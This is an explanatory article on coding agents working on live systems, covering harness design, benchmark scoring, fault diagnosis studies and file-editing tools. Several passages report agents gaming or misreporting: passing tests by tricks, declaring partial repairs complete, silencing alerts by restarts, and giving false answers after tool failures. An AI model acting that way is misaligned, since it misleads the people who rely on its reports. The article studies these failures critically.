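# Coding agents on production systems: inspection, tool use, testing and stopping

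## How coding agents work and what production systems demand of them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly running commands, reading the results and choosing its next action, until it ends the task or someone stops it. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known examples. Earlier AI tools for programmers finished a line or wrote a function, and a person then had to run the code and deal with any problems. Agents also run the code and work on the problems themselves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that five leading agents wrote within six months.

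Much of this work happens on a copy of the code, where a mistake wastes little more than time. A production system is software in live use, so a mistake there affects real users or data. An agent with enough access to fix an outage can generally also cause one.

### One bug fix from request to report

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, uses the simple example of a command-line search program that crashes on an empty search. The developer starts the agent in the project's directory and types: "Empty searches crash. Make them print no results and return 0." (A program returns 0 to signal that it ran without error.) The developer also tells the agent to keep other searches working as they do now and to ask before changing how people call the program.

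The language model only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including running tool calls and enforcing permissions. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that can run Claude Fable 5 and other models. The harness begins by assembling the model's input from standing instructions, a list of tools and the developer's request. A tool is a function that the harness makes available, such as reading a file or running a terminal command. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The harness finds that request in the model's text, executes it and returns the output as more text.

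In the search example, the model might first request a search for every line in the project that mentions `empty_query`. The harness runs the search and returns a handful of matches. The model then requests the most promising file, `app/cli.py`, and might find that the code takes the first word of the query without checking that there is one. It requests an edit, but the file on disk changes only when the harness carries out that request. Next the model requests the tests that concern empty searches, and the harness returns a line such as "2 failed, 14 passed". The harness adds this line to the model's input, the model revises its edit, and the harness runs the tests again. Once they pass, the model reviews all the changes, runs a style checker, a type checker and the whole test suite, and writes the developer a short report. Because the report contains no tool call, the harness treats the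 task as finished.

Each round of this loop, an action and its result, is called a step, and the full record of the steps is the trajectory. A patch is the set of changes to the code, and self-tests are the tests that the agent chose to run on its own work. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the conversation each time. A long task can therefore fill the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. When the conversation exceeds a set threshold, the harness condenses it before continuing. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes this design as common to Claude Code and Codex.

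Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, write the loop down formally:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

$$(e_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it chooses, $e_t$ is the true state of the files and machines, and $o_{t+1}$ is the output that comes back. The sign $\sim$ marks a draw from a probability distribution, so the same model can act differently on the same context. The model controls only $a_t$, which it chooses from $h_t$ without access to $e_t$. If no step has inspected a server, that server's condition does not affect the choice.

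The model decides which files to read, what to edit, which tests to run, whether the output is convincing and when to write the closing report. The people who build and configure the harness decide beforehand which tools exist, which calls need a person's approval, how much of the history the model receives and how long a run may last. They usually also confine the commands to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and services the agent can reach.

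These choices can considerably affect an agent's performance. *Coding agent fundamentals* reports that the software company LangChain raised its score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run a check on its code instead of just rereading it and declaring it correct. But a more elaborate harness does not necessarily make a better agent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. With 50 tasks and two runs of each, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but probably not one as large as LangChain's.

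### How tests score a patch and train a model

The usual way of measuring such agents goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made from the history of real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that had resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one test go from failing to passing. For each task, the agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to produce a patch.

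One task described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) comes from the mathematics library SymPy. A function called `kernS` crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and a hidden test checks that it now returns the right expression. Tests like this one, which failed before the original fix and passed after it, are called fail-to-pass tests. The evaluator also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the original fix, to check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if all these tests pass, so a partial fix earns no credit. The tests can also be wrong, failing good patches or passing bad ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts one in five of the "solved" patches from top agents as incorrect.

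Developers train agents with much the same machinery. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times inside a sandbox, a program runs the tests on each final patch, and the training procedure makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, give the standard reward as a product over the task's $m$ tests,

$$R(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} o_i(s)$$

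where $o_i(s)$ is 1 if the final code $s$ passes test $i$ and 0 if it fails. A single failure makes the whole reward zero. The rule is sound but wasteful, because when every attempt at a hard task fails, the attempts all look alike and the model learns nothing from them. Paying for the share of tests passed sounds gentler and works worse. Most tests in a repository pass before the agent has touched anything, so a patch that does nothing already earns most of the reward, and in the experiments of Xu and colleagues training on the raw share collapsed. With the all-or-nothing reward, a 30-billion-parameter open model went from solving 26.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had screened, to 34.6%. A reward that gave more weight to the tests that fewer patches passed, along with credit for progress partway through a run, brought it to 38.3%.

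The all-or-nothing reward depends only on the final code. An agent that stops halfway to ask a sensible question gets zero. One that wanders for two hundred steps and then passes the tests gets full marks, and so does one that passes by a trick (reward hacking). This kind of training also puts nothing at risk. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a 14-billion-parameter model on such tasks, describes a sandbox with no network connection. The leading companies may well reward other things too, but tests are automatic and take few resources, unlike judgement.

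### The vocabulary of live systems

Suppose the search program now runs a shop's website search. The developer's patch goes through several steps before it reaches customers. A continuous integration service builds the software and runs its tests automatically whenever someone proposes a change. The team then tries the new version in staging, a copy of the system that resembles production but serves no real customers. Next, the team deploys the new version by installing it on the machines that serve customers. Many companies run those machines with Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads copies of a program over many computers and keeps as many running as the operators have specified. An agent that repairs one running copy by hand can lose its fix as soon as Kubernetes replaces that copy.

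When something breaks, engineers rely on logs, metrics, traces and alerts. Logs are lines of text that a program writes about events as it runs. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as the share of searches that fail. A trace follows one request through all the programs that handle it and records where the time went or where the error arose. An alert is a message sent automatically when a metric crosses a limit the team has set, and at night it wakes someone up. The person who receives it often works in site reliability engineering (SRE), which applies the methods of software engineering to keeping live systems running.

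*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the available signals revealed too little to diagnose a problem. Users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Until the team added traces, it could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools.

The quickest remedy for a bad deployment is often a rollback, which returns the code to an earlier working version. A rollback does not restore customer records that the bad version deleted. To recover those, the team needs a backup, a separate copy of the data kept where the same mistake could not reach it. Even a working update can do harm if it interrupts work in progress, so Anthropic's team kept old and new versions of its assistant running side by side and moved traffic across gradually.

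### What makes production work messy

Even the toy request is ambiguous, because "print no results" can mean printing the words "no results" or printing nothing. In a benchmark, a hidden test determines which reading is correct, while a developer can clarify the request if the agent asks. Requests about live systems tend to be even less detailed ("checkout is slow, please look"), and some of the most important constraints, such as a midnight export that must not fail, are known to someone but not written down. The signals are also noisy. A log can hold thousands of old, harmless errors, a test can fail one time in twenty for reasons unrelated to the change, and one database fault can set off alerts in ten services that depend on it.

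A production system can change between an agent's steps because a colleague deploys a new version or traffic doubles, which leaves the context $h_t$ out of date. In the equations of Liu and colleagues, the environment changes only when the agent acts, which is a fair description of a sandbox. An agent in production also can't undo a sent email or a mistaken payment by restoring a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues can restart failed attempts from an earlier point because they save the disk after every turn, and their harness bans background processes so that the saved disk holds everything that matters.

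In production, the closest thing to a hidden test for success is a metric that returns to normal and stays there. Establishing that can take hours, and the metric can recover for unrelated reasons, such as customers being less active at night.

### Four decisions

The outcome therefore depends heavily on four decisions the model makes during a trajectory: what to inspect, what to change, what counts as proof and when to stop. Suppose the search bug from earlier is now live on the shop's website. A capable agent reproduces the crash and looks at what changed shortly before the crashes began. It makes the smallest edit that removes the cause and leaves untidy code nearby alone. Before it treats the bug as fixed and stops, it confirms on the version customers use that the failing search now works and that other searches return the same results as before. If a missing permission or an ambiguous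 request blocks the work, it stops sooner and asks.

An agent that is a liability may write code as well as a useful one. It edits the first suspicious file, goes on to rewrite the rest of the module, accepts a test it wrote itself as proof, and either reports success too early or keeps making changes after the problem is fixed and breaks something. The practical difference is how much a person has to recheck. If someone must recheck all four decisions after every run, the agent has saved little work, and on a live system the recheck may come too late to prevent damage.

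In late 2026, coding agents perform well on clear tasks whose results a program can check. Liu and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 72.3% of single attempts at tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work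 of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

Coding agents are particularly weak at deciding what to inspect. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 real codebases containing 4,068 known bugs and told them only to find and fix what was broken. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On a subset of 20 codebases, Sol fixed 75.3% when it was also given the original bug reports. Telling it where to look helped far less than telling it what had gone wrong. It fixed 11.0% when given the names of the files that needed fixing, and 19.2% when given the exact line ranges. The 4.7% figure somewhat understates what agents can do, because fixing a real bug that no maintainer had recorded earned no credit and the test did not include the newest models.

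## Inspecting a running system to find a fault

Lieret and colleagues showed on stored code that coding agents repair most bugs that someone describes to them but few that they have to find themselves. Finding a fault in a live system is harder still. The agent usually starts from a symptom, such as an alert about slow checkouts, and the broken part may be a database several calls away from the service that raised the alert. Engineers call this search for the original fault "root cause analysis".

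*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes finding a fault as repeated hypothesis testing. Two studies from 2026 provide much of the evidence on how well agents do this. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents live systems with planted faults. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,000 trajectories of agents diagnosing faults from stored logs, metrics and traces. It also sorted 154 failed runs of one agent by type of error. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50 of those runs and on Qwen 3.5 Plus, a much cheaper model, in the other 104.

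### From symptom to cause

The agent must first confirm which system it is inspecting. The same commands work on staging and production, and often a single line in a configuration file determines which one responds. A healthy staging copy does not show that production is healthy. Agents have also mistaken production for a test system, which can lead them to do real damage. Clark and colleagues do not test this step, because they connect the agent to the right machines beforehand.

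The agent then needs to know what normal looks like. In a case from Google's chapter, engineers had graphs from before a slowdown, so they could tell that a customer's application had become almost ten times slower and was using nearly four times its usual processor time. The graphs also showed that traffic had not grown and that the slowdown had begun on a Saturday, when nobody was deploying anything. Agents often leave out this comparison. Lu and colleagues found no check against a healthy period in 26% of Sonnet's failed runs and 52% of Qwen's. In one SREGym problem, a shop's frontend was missing a setting it needed to send requests. An agent called Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit, which was part of that service's ordinary configuration. Stratus never inspected the frontend in any run.

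Next the agent gathers signals. Missing data can be a signal, since a service that is down writes no errors. Lu and colleagues found that the agent had taken missing data as a sign of health in 30% of Sonnet's failures and 44% of Qwen's. It had put too much trust in the most prominent anomaly, which often comes from a service affected by the fault, in 42% of Sonnet's failures and 33% of Qwen's. Sonnet's most common error, in 86% of its failures, was to misread which side of a call a measurement described. This can lead the agent to blame the service that sends a request when the fault is in the service that receives it.

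Several explanations usually fit the first signals, so the agent should write down more than one. Clark and colleagues found that all their agents settled on the first plausible anomaly. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 failed diagnoses. In 57, the diagnosis ended before the model reached the true cause. In 35, the model listed the true cause below a wrong one, and in the other 8 it saw the evidence but lost track of it.

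The most useful observation is one that would turn out differently under each possible explanation. Suppose an application cannot reach its database, either because the network is broken or because the database is refusing connections. If the database's machine answers a ping (a small test message), the network is probably fine. Google adds that the ping has to come from the application's own server, because a firewall may block the engineer's laptop and make a working network look broken.

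Agents can make such an observation and not use it. In another SREGym problem, the fault was an invalid password on a data store called Valkey, and a service that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen a basic network check on Valkey succeed while the service's own connection failed, which fits a wrong password much better. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still concluded that the problem was memory.

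The last step is to confirm the cause. In Google's case, a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in a type of database query that often points to a missing index. Instead of adding an index right away, the engineers traced individual requests and found that images, which never touch that database, had also become slow, so a missing index was not the cause. The cause was a bug that created a permission record whenever anyone visited one path. A security scanner had created thousands of these records in half an hour, and the application was checking all of them on every request. Once the developers fixed the bug and deleted the records, the application returned to normal speed.

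Agents can name the correct cause of a fault without gathering the evidence to confirm it. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eleven models investigated 754 recorded incidents in two applications. GPT-5 did this in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. The models picked from a list of permitted components and fault types, so the cause was easier to guess than it would be on a real system.

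### SREGym: live systems with planted faults

SREGym consists of 90 problems. Each starts with a working application, such as a hotel booking site or a social network, running on a live Kubernetes cluster under simulated user traffic. SREGym then plants one or more faults, for example a wrong network port, buggy code, an overloaded machine or a disk that fails to read. Clark and colleagues plant defects rather than symptoms, because if a tool causes the symptom by dropping network packets, the only possible repair is to switch the tool off. The agent can search metrics, logs and traces, and can run `kubectl`, the command-line program for inspecting and changing a Kubernetes cluster.

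Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without noise, here meaning brief, unrelated faults that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. In the noisy runs, two of these faults began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each.

The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model compares with the known cause using nine yes-or-no questions. Three concern the fault's location, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the trouble began rather than one affected further along. Three concern the mechanism, including details such as the wrong port number, and three concern which components the fault involved and what effects it had. A diagnosis needs seven of the nine points to pass, so it fails if it misses any of the three areas completely. The agent submits again after the repair, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the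 system is healthy, for instance by measuring how many user requests succeed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the diagnoses and was also the model in two of the four tested combinations, so it could have favoured those two. But on a sample of 100 diagnoses, it agreed with a human expert 95 times, more often than GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 did as judges.

Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, an agent built for reliability work. Each agent had three attempts at every problem and 30 minutes per attempt. The table gives success rates in percent, first without noise and then with it.

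| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |

Diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every combination, by about ten points in three of the four. Agents mistook a passing disturbance for the incident, and in several runs they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit that disturbance. Noise affected repair less, since an agent that fixes the wrong thing can see that the symptom persists and try again. Stratus with Sonnet was the exception because it investigated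 so much more under noise that it often ran out of time.

The models date from early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. But real systems are harder than the ones in SREGym, whose largest application has 40 services, while big internet companies run thousands. Each SREGym problem is also a single incident, unlike the continuous series of changes in *SRE-Marathon* (2026).

### Faults below the application and faults that combine

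Clark and colleagues took 34 of SREGym's problems from older benchmarks, where most faults are single mistakes in an application or its settings. Another 13 involve kinds of failure new in SREGym, including hardware faults and combinations of faults. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired it in 60.8% of runs on the older problems, but in only 28.2% on the new kinds. The share fell from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex and from 63.7% to 17.9% for Stratus with Sonnet.

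The size of the drop is uncertain, because 13 problems with three attempts each give only 39 runs per agent. With noise, Claude Code scored 48.7% on the new kinds, close to its 52.0% on the older problems, and it is hard to see why noise would help. Codex and Stratus did badly on the new kinds in both conditions.

One of these problems makes a disk occasionally return errors when a program reads a file. The databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". In nine runs by three agents, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, or two points out of nine, and none earned a point for the mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or an application that handled errors badly. They never proposed reading the operating system's hardware messages or the disk's health record, which human engineers routinely do when they see that error. Even an agent without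 access to the disk could have named it as a possible cause.

When two faults combine, agents tend to find one and stop. In one SREGym problem, a setting makes programs clear unused memory far too often, in an environment that is already short of capacity. In one run, the agent never looked at the setting. It saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the frontend and another service, though that service took only microseconds to do its work. The agent concluded that someone had added a network delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction, and it proposed removing the delay. Such a delay would have accounted for the gap, but it did not exist.

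Stronger models still make partial repairs. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on broken business applications. Twelve of the 20 tasks had more than one fault. In 595 runs on those tasks, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair, and in 549 of them it declared the work complete. Only 15 passed. The study did not grade diagnoses, so some of these agents may have found the second fault but failed to repair it.

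### A retry storm in numbers

One of SREGym's combined failures involves retries in a hotel booking application that handles 3,000 requests per second. When a call from one service to another gets no answer, the caller tries again, which helps if the problem was a brief network fault. Clark and colleagues made the retry settings far too aggressive. Each call times out after 50 milliseconds, and the caller retries up to 30 times. These settings do no harm while answers arrive within 50 milliseconds. The benchmark then briefly puts the processors under stress, and the answers start to arrive too late.

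Consider a service that normally receives one call per user request. In the worst case every attempt times out, so each request produces one original call and 30 retries:

$$3{,}000 \times (1 + 30) = 93{,}000 \text{ calls per second}$$

If the retries run back to back, the 31 attempts take 31 × 50 milliseconds, or 1.55 seconds. The load can therefore grow 31-fold in under two seconds with no extra customers.

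When the stress on the processors ends, the overload continues because callers keep retrying. Suppose the service can answer 5,000 calls per second, enough for the normal 3,000. It is now receiving up to 93,000. Calls wait in a queue for longer than 50 milliseconds, so the callers give up and retry, which keeps the queue full. The service may also spend much of its time on answers that nobody is waiting for any more.

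Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied this type of failure in public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they collected, and at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable failures. They also derived a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger ends:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \times w_C}$$

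Here $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity, $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a system can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference cuts its capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the system is still overloaded. The formula gives a safe load of 1,000 / 2 = 500, so the system was already at risk at 700, before the interference.

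With 30 retries, $w_L$ is 31. If capacity does not also shrink, the hotel application would need room for 93,000 calls per second to be certain of recovering at its normal load. With at most two retries, it would need room for 9,000. The formula gives the load below which recovery is guaranteed, so a system above that load may still recover from a short disturbance. Companies accept some of this risk because protective mechanisms such as retries prevent or limit the vast majority of failures, as *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) points out.

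If an agent starts inspecting a retry storm after its trigger has passed, it finds busy processors and timeouts everywhere, which looks much like a rush of customers. To tell them apart, the agent can compare the number of requests entering the application with the number of calls reaching the overloaded service. Both rise in a rush, but only the calls to the service rise in a retry storm. Adding machines may be enough to handle a rush, but to end a retry storm, operators usually have to turn away some traffic or restart services to clear the queues. They also have to lower the retry limit to keep the storm from coming back.

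In some SREGym problems, a harmful application setting, such as a retry limit, interacts with a cap on processor time or memory. The agents reliably found the setting, which shows up in traces and configuration files, but almost never found the cap, which produces no error message. Codex found the cap in one run but then dismissed the setting as a side effect, and no agent connected the two in any run.

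A half-correct answer may be more useful here than its score reflects. The researchers who first described metastable failures, quoted in Brooker (2021), place the root cause in the feedback loop rather than the trigger, because many different triggers can start the same loop. By that standard, an agent that finds the retry limit has found the more important half of the answer. Some agents restored service by correcting that limit and restarting the affected programs, but with the cap still in place, the system is less able to absorb the next disturbance.

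### How right and wrong investigations differ

SREGym scores the final diagnosis, while Lu and colleagues studied how agents reach one. For 500 incidents in a train-booking application, they marked the route each fault took, service by service, to the one that raised the alarm. They then ran nine agents on the incidents with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and reran one of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

With Qwen, the agents named the faulty service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases. General-purpose agents that could keep choosing new queries as evidence came in did best, beating all five agents designed for root cause analysis. Switching to the stronger model made more difference than choosing among the best agents, and raised one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, from 79.2% to 90.0%.

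Naming the right service did not mean that an agent understood the incident. Lu and colleagues compared the links in the agent's account of how the fault had spread, $E$, with the true links, $E^{*}$:

$$\text{Edge F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap E^{*}|}{|E| + |E^{*}|}$$

If there are three links and an agent reports three, two of them correct, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. No agent averaged more than 0.67, even on the cases it got right, and switching to Sonnet barely changed the figure. An engineer deciding which services need repair or cleanup would be relying on a map with many wrong or missing connections.

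Successful runs mostly stayed with services along the fault's route and used the result of one query to choose the next. Failed runs queried unrelated services or repeated shallow searches. Sonnet followed up relevant evidence from its previous query in 54.3% of rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. Sonnet also measured a specific suspect's resource use, such as memory or processor use, in 82.8% of its runs. Qwen did so in 16.6% and otherwise kept searching logs and traces. The gap between the models was larger when the fault was farther from the alarm. With ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen's score fell from 85.5% for faults two links away to 57.1% for faults five links away, while Sonnet's stayed above 85% throughout.

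More searching did not fix a bad investigation. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, by up to 11.4 rounds on average, no doubt partly because hard cases take longer. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis from recorded incidents, shows a similar pattern across models. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated too long tended to list side symptoms as causes, which lowered their scores. Every model scored below 50% when the benchmark appeared in May, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

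Lu and colleagues also tested whether correcting the errors they had found would improve accuracy. They gave agents a summary of the available data before the first query and a list of common mistakes to avoid, and added a check of the conclusion against the evidence before submission. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. Many of these tests had only 57 incidents, so the smallest gain amounts to two extra correct answers. The most reliable result comes from one agent that attempted 400 incidents five times each, and its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. This is good evidence that poor procedure causes some wrong answers. But agents confused the two sides of a call about as often as before, so a checklist seems to help more with evidence an agent forgets to collect than with evidence it misunderstands.

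### Repairs without a diagnosis

In SREGym, agents that submitted a correct diagnosis repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the combination and the noise. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. In some of these cases, the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. In others, it saw that its first repair had failed and formed a better theory. SREGym does not grade that later theory, so an agent graded as wrong may still have understood the fault by the time it repaired the system.

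There is a strong case for giving an agent credit for such repairs. Customers need a working service more than an explanation, and Google tells its engineers not to start by looking for the root cause in a major outage. The engineers working on the slow application moved it to more powerful machines before they knew the cause, because the customer had a launch the following week.

A remedy can remove a symptom without removing its cause. For example, a program that slowly leaks memory works for a while after a restart and then fails again. In a retry storm, by contrast, a restart can break the loop that keeps the failure going. The two restarts look the same from outside, and only a diagnosis shows whether the agent has removed the cause. Claude Code and Codex relied heavily on restarts, and the `kubectl` command group they used for them made up 29% to 40% of their changes to the system.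 Clark and colleagues also report that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by silencing the alert.

Fu and colleagues deal with this by restarting the affected service or repeating whatever triggered the fault, then checking that the repair is still in place. In 782 of 1,948 failed runs, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not survive this test. The test is fairer than asking for a written explanation, which an agent can get right by guessing. However, the evaluator must know what caused the fault, and in a real incident nobody knows that yet.

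A repair without a diagnosis should count as restoring service, but not as resolving the incident. An agent that restarts a service to end an outage should save the logs first, since the restart may erase them. It should also report that the cause is still unknown.

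## Using tools to edit code and repair services

After correctly diagnosing a problem, the agent still has to call a tool to change a file or restart a service, and it learns the result only from the text the tool returns. A badly designed tool can make a simple change hard to carry out, and the agent can mistake a failed step for a success if the reply is misleading.

### What a tool call contains

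Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to outside systems, gives each tool a unique name and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts. The model uses these details to decide when to call a tool and with which arguments. A request for recent logs from the shop's search service might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "query_logs",
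  "arguments": { "service": "search", "minutes": 10 }
}
```

The harness checks the arguments against the schema before it runs the tool. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) format, the reply contains text (here, the log lines) and an `isError` field, which should be true if the tool failed.

An error message helps a model correct a tool call only if the model can read it. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which the model sees and can recover from, from protocol errors, which it never sees. Suppose the model writes "ten" where the schema requires a number. If this were reported as a protocol error, the model would not know what to correct. Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to the standard, classifies invalid arguments as tool errors, so the model can read the message and repeat the call with a valid argument.

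### Replacing a few lines or rewriting the file

These design choices matter in the file-editing tool, for example. One option is for the model to rewrite the whole file with the change included. Another is string replacement, in which the model supplies the old and new text and the harness replaces the old with the new.

The Brazilian software company Zup built a coding agent, CodeGen, for its own developers and chose to have it edit files by string replacement rather than rewrite them whole. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) explains that models tend to cut off or leave out parts of long files when they rewrite them, so a one-line fix can delete a function several hundred lines further down. The team also found that clearer tool descriptions, argument schemas and error messages improved reliability more consistently than prompt changes. The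 paper gives no measurements, so this is the judgement of one experienced team.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how tools affect an agent's performance by running GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. The model solved 10.3% of the tasks when it had to edit files with ordinary shell commands, and 15.0% when it had a command that replaced a range of lines and then displayed the result. The score rose to 18.0% when the command also ran a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, and rejected edits that introduced serious errors. Adding the linter raised the total by only nine tasks, which could partly be luck. More elaborate tools did not always help. The model solved 15.7% with no special search tool but only 12.0% with one that showed matches one at a time, because it tended to page through every match.

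Newer models still make edits that fail. String replacement requires an exact match, so one wrong space makes the edit fail. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Edit*, found that 93.4% of GPT-5's edits succeeded, compared with 76% to 82% for three other models. They then had the main model describe each edit in plain language and a smaller model carry it out, while a second small model picked out the relevant code from each file. With this arrangement, 94% to 96% of the three models' edits succeeded, but the share of tasks they solved rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. A failed replacement apparently slows the agent more than it reduces correctness, because the agent sees the error and tries again. Similarly, *CODESTRUCT* (2026) found that when GPT-5-mini lost a more structured edit tool and was left with string replacement, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points but its costs rose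 by 38.7%.

Replacement can also fail when the old text appears in several places, which caused all 11 failures among 97 edits in *Copy-as-Decode* (2026). Rewriting the file avoids both problems. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), replacement and rewriting performed about equally well with DeepSeek models and used similar numbers of tokens, since a replacement includes both the old code and the new. Replacement therefore makes the most sense for long files, where a rewrite uses far more tokens and gives the model more chances to leave something out.

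Exact matching also helps when other people are changing the same system. If a colleague has altered the relevant lines since the agent read them, the edit fails visibly because the old text is gone, whereas an edit that refers to line numbers still goes through. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that line-number edits almost always applied, but linter checks then revealed significant damage to the code. CodeGen's prompt includes an instruction to read a file before editing it, but the tool doesn't enforce this, so exact matching is a useful extra safeguard.

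Some harnesses relax the match so that edits with small errors can still be applied. The edit tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine methods in turn. One of the loosest requires the first and last lines to match but only a rough similarity in between. Each relaxation saves some retries but makes the edit more likely to change the wrong code, which is usually worse than a rejected edit when the code will run in production.

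### Failures that raise no error

A misplaced edit is one example of a silent failure, where a tool reports success although something has gone wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes another, in which a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent calls them "the records".

Agents notice plausible wrong values from tools much less often than explicit errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made one tool call go wrong during each task and analysed 1,694 trials with six models. The agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials in which Kraishan had changed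 nothing. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result made no difference.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied how such failures affected agents' final answers. They tested four agents on tasks with files, databases and web services, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents admitted in 78.1% of runs that they had no answer and gave a false one in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because a truncated read had returned half the rows.

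To confirm that the content of the reply made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues repeated the test with the same fault in the same place and varied only what the tool returned. False answers followed 35.2% of partial results, 19.8% of empty results and 16.0% of explicit denials. "Fabricate" is a harsh word for what happens with partial results, since the agent in the revenue example added up the numbers correctly and had no sign that any were missing. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

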